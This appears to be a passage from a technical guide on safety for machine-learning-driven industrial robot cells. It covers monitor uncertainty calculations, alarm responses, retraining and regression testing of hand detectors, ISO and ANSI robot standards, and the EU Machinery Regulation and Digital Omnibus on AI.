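u(f)² = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u(xᵢ)²,

where u is the standard uncertainty, or typical size of the error. Each measurement counts according to how strongly it affects the result.

Suppose a sensor measures the gap between a person and the arm every 0.1 seconds, with a standard uncertainty of 2 cm. The arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, and the system estimates the person's speed from the last two gaps, d₁ and d₂. If the speed stays constant, the person will come closer by 0.4 × (d₁ − d₂)/0.1 before the arm stops. The remaining margin is therefore

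5d₂ − 4d₁ − (the robot's travel and fixed allowances).

The calculated margin has a standard uncertainty of 2 × √(5² + 4²), or about 12.8 cm, more than six times that of the distance. If the calculated margin is 10 cm and the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the true margin is negative is about 22%. A monitor that used only the calculated margin would let the robot continue. For about 98% confidence that the gap is sufficient, the monitor would have to require a calculated margin of 26 cm.

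Comparing gaps measured half a second apart would reduce the 26 cm to about 8 cm, but the speed would then be a half-second average and could miss a sudden lunge. If the system assumed a fixed 1.6 m/s instead of measuring speed, it would need only 4 cm for sensor error. Measuring speed can still save space when people move slowly, but less than the nominal distances suggest.

Baek used such calculations to check limits from safety standards during operation, in simulation and on real robots, and reports that accounting for uncertainty improved performance by more than 60% on average. This average indicates little about the benefit in a shared cell, because it covers three quite different applications, including the choice of grasps for a humanoid robot, with widely varying results.

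The rule also relies on an uncertainty figure that was correct at calibration. If somebody knocks the sensor and every reading becomes 5 cm too long, the calculation still uses an uncertainty of 2 cm. Engineers therefore need a separate check for these shifts, such as one that uses the marks on the belt frame.

### Choosing a response

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, but Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks. The table gives examples of how this could happen in a production cell.

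| Situation at the alarm | Effect of stopping at once | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty arm above the belt | Usually safe | None needed |
| Soldering iron on a joint | The iron keeps heating the motor | Lift the iron a few centimetres, then stop |
| Heavy part on a suction gripper | The part falls if the stop also cuts the vacuum | Stop the arm but keep the vacuum on |
| Gripper pressing a hand against a fixture | The hand remains trapped | Stop, release the pressure and let a person push the arm away |

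The alternatives need testing too. Lifting a hot iron is a sensible response to a light meter's alarm, but less so if somebody is leaning over the table. The response should therefore depend on where people are as well as what the arm is doing, and it should not rely on the component whose failure caused the alarm.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared responses by restarting simulated runs from saved moments. Of 66 failed runs with OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 had a moment from which continuing would have succeeded at least half the time. The number rose to 33 with a fixed recovery movement, in which the arm paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and then withdrew. With π0.5 the number was 25 of 55 for either response, and in two tests with artificially disturbed movements the recovery made the results worse. The recovery movement was designed for a simulation without people. In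 a shared cell, lowering and opening the gripper could drop a part on somebody's hand.

Late alarms also limited the benefit. In the runs that recovery could have saved, the last chance to start it came at a median of step 64 out of 220, but the monitor that checked for progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

A robot can also ask a person for help. Kanta and colleagues describe KnowNo, a method in which a robot that is unsure of its plan stops safely or requests human assistance. Asking for help is suitable when the classifier does not recognize a part, but not when a collision is imminent. The arm should be stationary before the operator reaches in.

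A mild response also reduces the time lost to false alarms. If each of the 198 false alarms in the earlier example only slowed the arm and delayed work by ten seconds, the total delay would be 33 minutes instead of 6.6 hours. The factory could then use a more sensitive threshold for slowing down and reserve the full stop for stronger evidence or for a person inside the protective distance.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the response by choosing random points at which to withdraw the robot's permission to act, then comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Random points alone may miss a short dangerous phase. If the iron touches the joint for 0.3 seconds in a 30-second cycle, 100 random stops have a 37% chance of missing that phase, and even 300 have a 5% chance. Engineers should also trigger alarms when the arm grips, presses, heats or lets go.

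## Retraining and re-approval under robot standards and machinery law

A factory often knows about a change weeks before it reaches the conveyor belt. Suppose a robot cell packs matt cartons, and the sales department decides to sell one product in a box with a reflective film. In trials, the detector often gets the shiny box's position wrong, so the engineers photograph several hundred of these boxes and retrain the detector. The safety case then covers neither the new box nor the retrained detector.

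The work required after retraining depends on what the detector does. In one version of the cell, it only locates the box for the arm, and a certified laser scanner stops the arm when somebody comes close. In another, the same network also detects the operator's hands and triggers the brake, as in the simulated version of CORAL. Retraining the network for a new box then changes a safety function, even if nobody intended to change it.

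### Who must be told

The buyer who orders the film is unlikely to think of it as a safety matter, so the factory needs a rule that every change of packaging, lamps, cameras or gloves is referred to one named person responsible for the cell.

That person should tell the integrator, who knows what the risk assessment assumed, and whoever trained the detector. Operators on every shift need to know when the trial starts and what to do if the arm misses a box, because otherwise they may reach in. Maintenance staff should leave the camera and lamps alone between the training pictures and the tests. If an outside body certified the hand detection, that body should hear about the new version before anyone installs it. The robot maker rarely needs to know, unless the new box exceeds the arm's limits.

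### Which assumptions to recheck

The film can affect much more than the detector's ability to find boxes.

| Assumption | How the film could make it false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds hands over the belt | Glare hides a hand, or the film shows its mirror image | Reaches over the new box, with and without gloves |
| The laser scanner detects people | A stack of shiny boxes deflects the beam | Move a test object around the stacks |
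| The gripper holds the box during a sudden stop | The film is slippery | Protective stops at full speed with a full box |
| Contact stays below the force limits | The box is heavier or has harder edges | Force measurements where a hand could get trapped |
| The operator seldom reaches in | The arm drops or misses more boxes | Count the reaches during the trial |

The new box can also change how familiar objects look to the camera. If a bright reflection from the box makes the camera halve its exposure, a dark glove that used to give a pixel value of 40 will give about 20. Although the glove and the lamps have not changed, the network may no longer detect the hand.

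### Which tests to repeat

With two detectors and two kinds of box, there are four combinations to consider.

| | Matt cartons | Reflective boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector | The original evidence | Shows whether retraining is necessary, and whether the factory can go back |
| Retrained detector | Shows whether retraining has done any damage | Shows whether retraining has worked |

Retraining a detector to handle reflective boxes can make it worse at its old work, much as CORAL's classifier got worse in bright light while it was being trained on dim pictures. Including old pictures in the new training set makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Engineers in a hurry may test the retrained detector only on reflective boxes and miss the problem. Testing it again under the old conditions, which is called regression testing, can reveal it.

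A regression test should compare the earlier and retrained detectors case by case, because they can miss different hands even when their totals match. Suppose that each misses 10 hands in the same 2,000 recorded reaches over matt cartons, but eight of the retrained detector's misses are hands that the earlier one found. If all eight were in dark gloves, which appear in only 100 of the recordings, the retrained detector misses at least 8% of the hands in dark gloves.

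Comparing detectors case by case also reveals a decline sooner. Suppose the earlier detector missed 12 hands and the retrained one misses 20. Two equally good detectors tested on separate recordings would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about one time in ten. The evidence is much stronger if both were tested on the same recordings, and the retrained detector missed nine hands that the earlier one found and found one that the earlier one missed. If the detectors were equally good, each of those ten differences would be equally likely to favor either detector, so the chance of nine or more favoring the earlier one would be 11/1,024, or about 1%.

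Engineers also need fresh recordings for the final test. If they train ten versions, none of them reliable enough, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Using the same recordings for every attempt causes a related problem, because the engineers gradually select the version that happens to do well on those recordings.

Recordings cannot replace braking tests on the cell itself, but a dummy hand is enough for these tests. If the engineers have switched to a larger network, they must measure the reaction time again, since each extra tenth of a second added 26 cm to the protective distance in the earlier example. They also have to reset the thresholds of any runtime monitor that uses the network's confidence or internal features, because those thresholds were set for the old network. The old network's record of safe operation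 does not apply to the new one either.

### How to return to the earlier model

Before the new detector controls anything, it can run beside the old one for a week on live pictures of matt cartons. Engineers then review every picture where the two disagree. The factory can then introduce the reflective boxes at low speed and raise the speed in steps.

It should also decide beforehand what would make it return to the earlier model, for example a single undetected hand or more than three dropped boxes in a thousand, and who may give the order. To go back, the engineers need the earlier model's file as well as its camera settings, calibration, confidence thresholds and monitor limits. If they shortened the exposure to suit the film and forget to restore it, the earlier model will receive images unlike those in its training set.

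Reloading the earlier detector returns the cell to its approved state only if the reflective boxes are also off the belt, because the original tests covered that detector with matt cartons. If the detector only locates boxes, a mistake here mainly delays production. But if it also protects hands, the operator has to stop the arm and clear the belt before anybody loads the earlier version.

After the switch, engineers can confirm that the right model is running by putting a few hundred stored pictures through the detector and comparing the outputs with the original ones. They can check the exposure and the camera's position separately, using a picture of a fixed target in the cell. Practising the whole procedure once before the new box goes into production would show whether anything is missing from the backup.

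### What ISO 10218 covers

Part 2 of the 2025 standard focuses on the robot application, which includes the workpieces and the task program (ISO, 2025). A new box therefore changes the application even if every machine in the cell stays the same. Part 1 is less relevant here because it covers only the robot (ISO, 2025).

Part 2 places intended use in the instruction handbook. A factory can see that the reflective box is outside the intended use if the handbook specifies "matt cartons up to 5 kg", but has no reason to check if it specifies only "cartons". For collaborative applications, part 2 has a separate clause on assessing the risk of contact between moving parts and operators. It also has clauses on payload settings, minimum distances and the validation of safety settings, all of which the new box could affect.

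The standard gives less guidance on later changes. Its requirements cover maintenance and repair, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the risk assessment must consider changes to the application. But the contents list of part 2 has no heading for later modification, retraining or machine learning. ISO lists four main changes from the 2011 edition, in the areas of the robot application, collaborative work, functional safety and cybersecurity. A network that triggers the brake presumably has to meet the general requirements for safety functions, and the integrator has to work out how these apply to a set of training images.

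Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. A technical report offers guidance and contains no requirements that an assessor could check a detector against. The two organizations have since worked on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide such requirements.

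### The user's duties in US standards

ISO notes that a user can also take on other roles, and a factory that retrains its own detector is doing part of an integrator's work. However, ISO standards do not set requirements for users, according to ISHN's *Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard Now Available for Purchase*. The American version therefore has a part 3 for users, which US experts wrote with help from Canada. Part 3 was approved on 7 October 2025 (The Robot Report) and covers what users must do to keep a cell safe after installation (Robotics & Automation News).

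ANSI (2026) describes part 3 of R15.08, a newer US standard for mobile robots, as emphasizing "management of change" for both the robot application and its current operating environment. Under such a rule, the film would be a reason for a review even before anyone retrained the detector. The standard does not apply to a fixed arm beside a belt, but a factory could adopt the same practice there.

### Machines that learn under the Machinery Regulation

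The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable when it goes on the market. Under the recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, the assessment should also address software updates the manufacturer already foresees. An integrator who expects to retrain the detector for each new kind of packaging should therefore assess the risks of retraining from the start.

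The control system of such a machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space. It must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for one year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. For all machines, the regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazard, including changes the machine makes while it learns. CORAL's classifier could therefore keep learning which box a part belongs in, provided nothing it learns can make the arm dangerous.

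Machines must also log each version of safety software uploaded after they enter service and keep the record for five years after the upload. The regulation requires this log only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so a factory that wants to find out which detector was running when a hand went undetected should arrange access to such records.

It is unclear which detectors count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing company, says the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term and that its meaning is interpreted far more broadly than many technologists might assume. A narrow reading covers only components that keep learning during operation, while a broad one also covers trained networks that stay fixed between updates.

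The answer affects who assesses the detector. A notified body is an independent organization that an EU country has authorized to assess products. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a notified body must be involved for the categories in part A of the regulation's first annex, which include self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions. Part B includes devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these devices without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonized (officially recognized European) standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

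| Detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Only locates boxes | No notified body | No notified body |
| Detects hands, built into the cell, fixed between updates | No notified body | Notified body |
| Detects hands, sold separately as a protective device, fixed between updates | Notified body, unless harmonized standards cover everything | Notified body |
| Detects hands and keeps learning | Notified body | Notified body |

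Following ISO 10218 will not settle whether a robot complies with the new regulation, because the European edition of part 1 refers to the requirements of the 2006 directive. In April 2026, the European Commission was still completing a review of about 670 standards for use under the new regulation. It planned to add restrictions where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as those on AI.

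### When the factory becomes the manufacturer

A factory that builds a cell for its own use is its manufacturer from the beginning. A factory that bought the cell takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it makes a "substantial modification". The European Union sets four conditions, all of which must be met:

- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
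- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The change requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The table applies these conditions to the packing cell. The answers are interpretations, since the regulation does not discuss such cases.

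| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The factory retrains the detector within limits that the integrator planned | No | The manufacturer foresaw the change |
| The factory retrains a detector that only locates boxes, and the scanner still works | Probably not | The risk to people has not increased |
| The factory fits an unplanned gripper with sharp edges and has to add a light curtain and modify the safety controller | Yes | All four conditions are met |
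| The reflective film hides hands, but the factory leaves the machine as it is | Probably not | The product has changed, not the machine |
| The factory retrains the hand detector without a plan from the integrator, and it misses more hands | Unclear | The risk has increased, but better training might be enough to correct it |

In the last case, an authority could argue that an unreliable hand detector requires another protective device, while the factory could reply that the detector only needs more training pictures of hands. The definition suits a new gripper better than a retrained network, whose behaviour can change completely without any new hardware. The film alone may never meet the definition, although it could be just as dangerous. Other duties can still apply, because EU countries may set their own rules for protecting people who use machinery.

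If the modification is substantial, the factory has to assess the risks, prepare the technical documentation, carry out the appropriate conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies. These duties apply only to the affected machine if the rest of the line is unaffected, and according to the recitals, the factory should not have to repeat tests on unaffected machines in the same assembly. Repairs that do not affect compliance, such as replacing a dead lamp with an identical one, are not substantial modifications.

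Much therefore depends on what the integrator planned. The handbook could permit retraining for boxes of a certain size, weight and reflectivity, and specify the regression tests and who approves the result. Permission to retrain for "any product" would be of little use, because the integrator could hardly have assessed the risks of every product.

Official guidance may eventually clarify the difficult cases, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of this guidance on 5 November 2026. None of them is devoted to substantial modification, and the editors had not yet agreed on the drafts about AI-supported safety functions.

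### The Digital Omnibus

Machinery was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The act lists other product laws in two sections. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems apply directly to products under the laws in section A. Only a few of its provisions apply to products under the laws in section B, where the requirements have to come from the product law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from section A to section B and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

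In return, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonized standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

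The European Union justifies the move by citing the specific nature of machinery, possible overlaps between the two laws and the need for simpler rules. The argument is reasonable for a sector in which about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized, because a small integrator would otherwise have to follow two laws for one hand detector. A single assessment could also cover the detector, the brake and the stopping distance together, because they work together to protect the operator.

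Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific safeguards until the new rules are ready. They accept that standards can provide some continuity but argue that they "cannot replace the law". They also fear that the Commission will weaken the requirements when it transfers them, and say that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

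The Omnibus partly supports that last point. One recital states that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", while the recital on machinery warns of possible overlaps. The objection about timing is weaker. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have protected workers before then even if machinery had stayed in section A. Moving machinery out of section A does add a different risk, because the AI Act's rules would have applied automatically on that date, whereas the new rules depend on the Commission finishing them in time and leaving nothing important out.

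Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the term "safety component" further. The Omnibus has already revised the AI Act's definition, which covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and components whose failure endangers either. A network that detects hands clearly qualifies. One that only locates boxes has no safety purpose, but it could still qualify if its errors sent the arm towards the operator and nothing else stopped it.

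A hand detector that goes into service in spring 2027 will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's rules on software logs and learning, but not to the AI Act's detailed requirements for training data. Until the delegated acts apply, the integrator, the factory and, where one is involved, the notified body will largely determine whether anyone checks that the detector's training pictures include reflective boxes.
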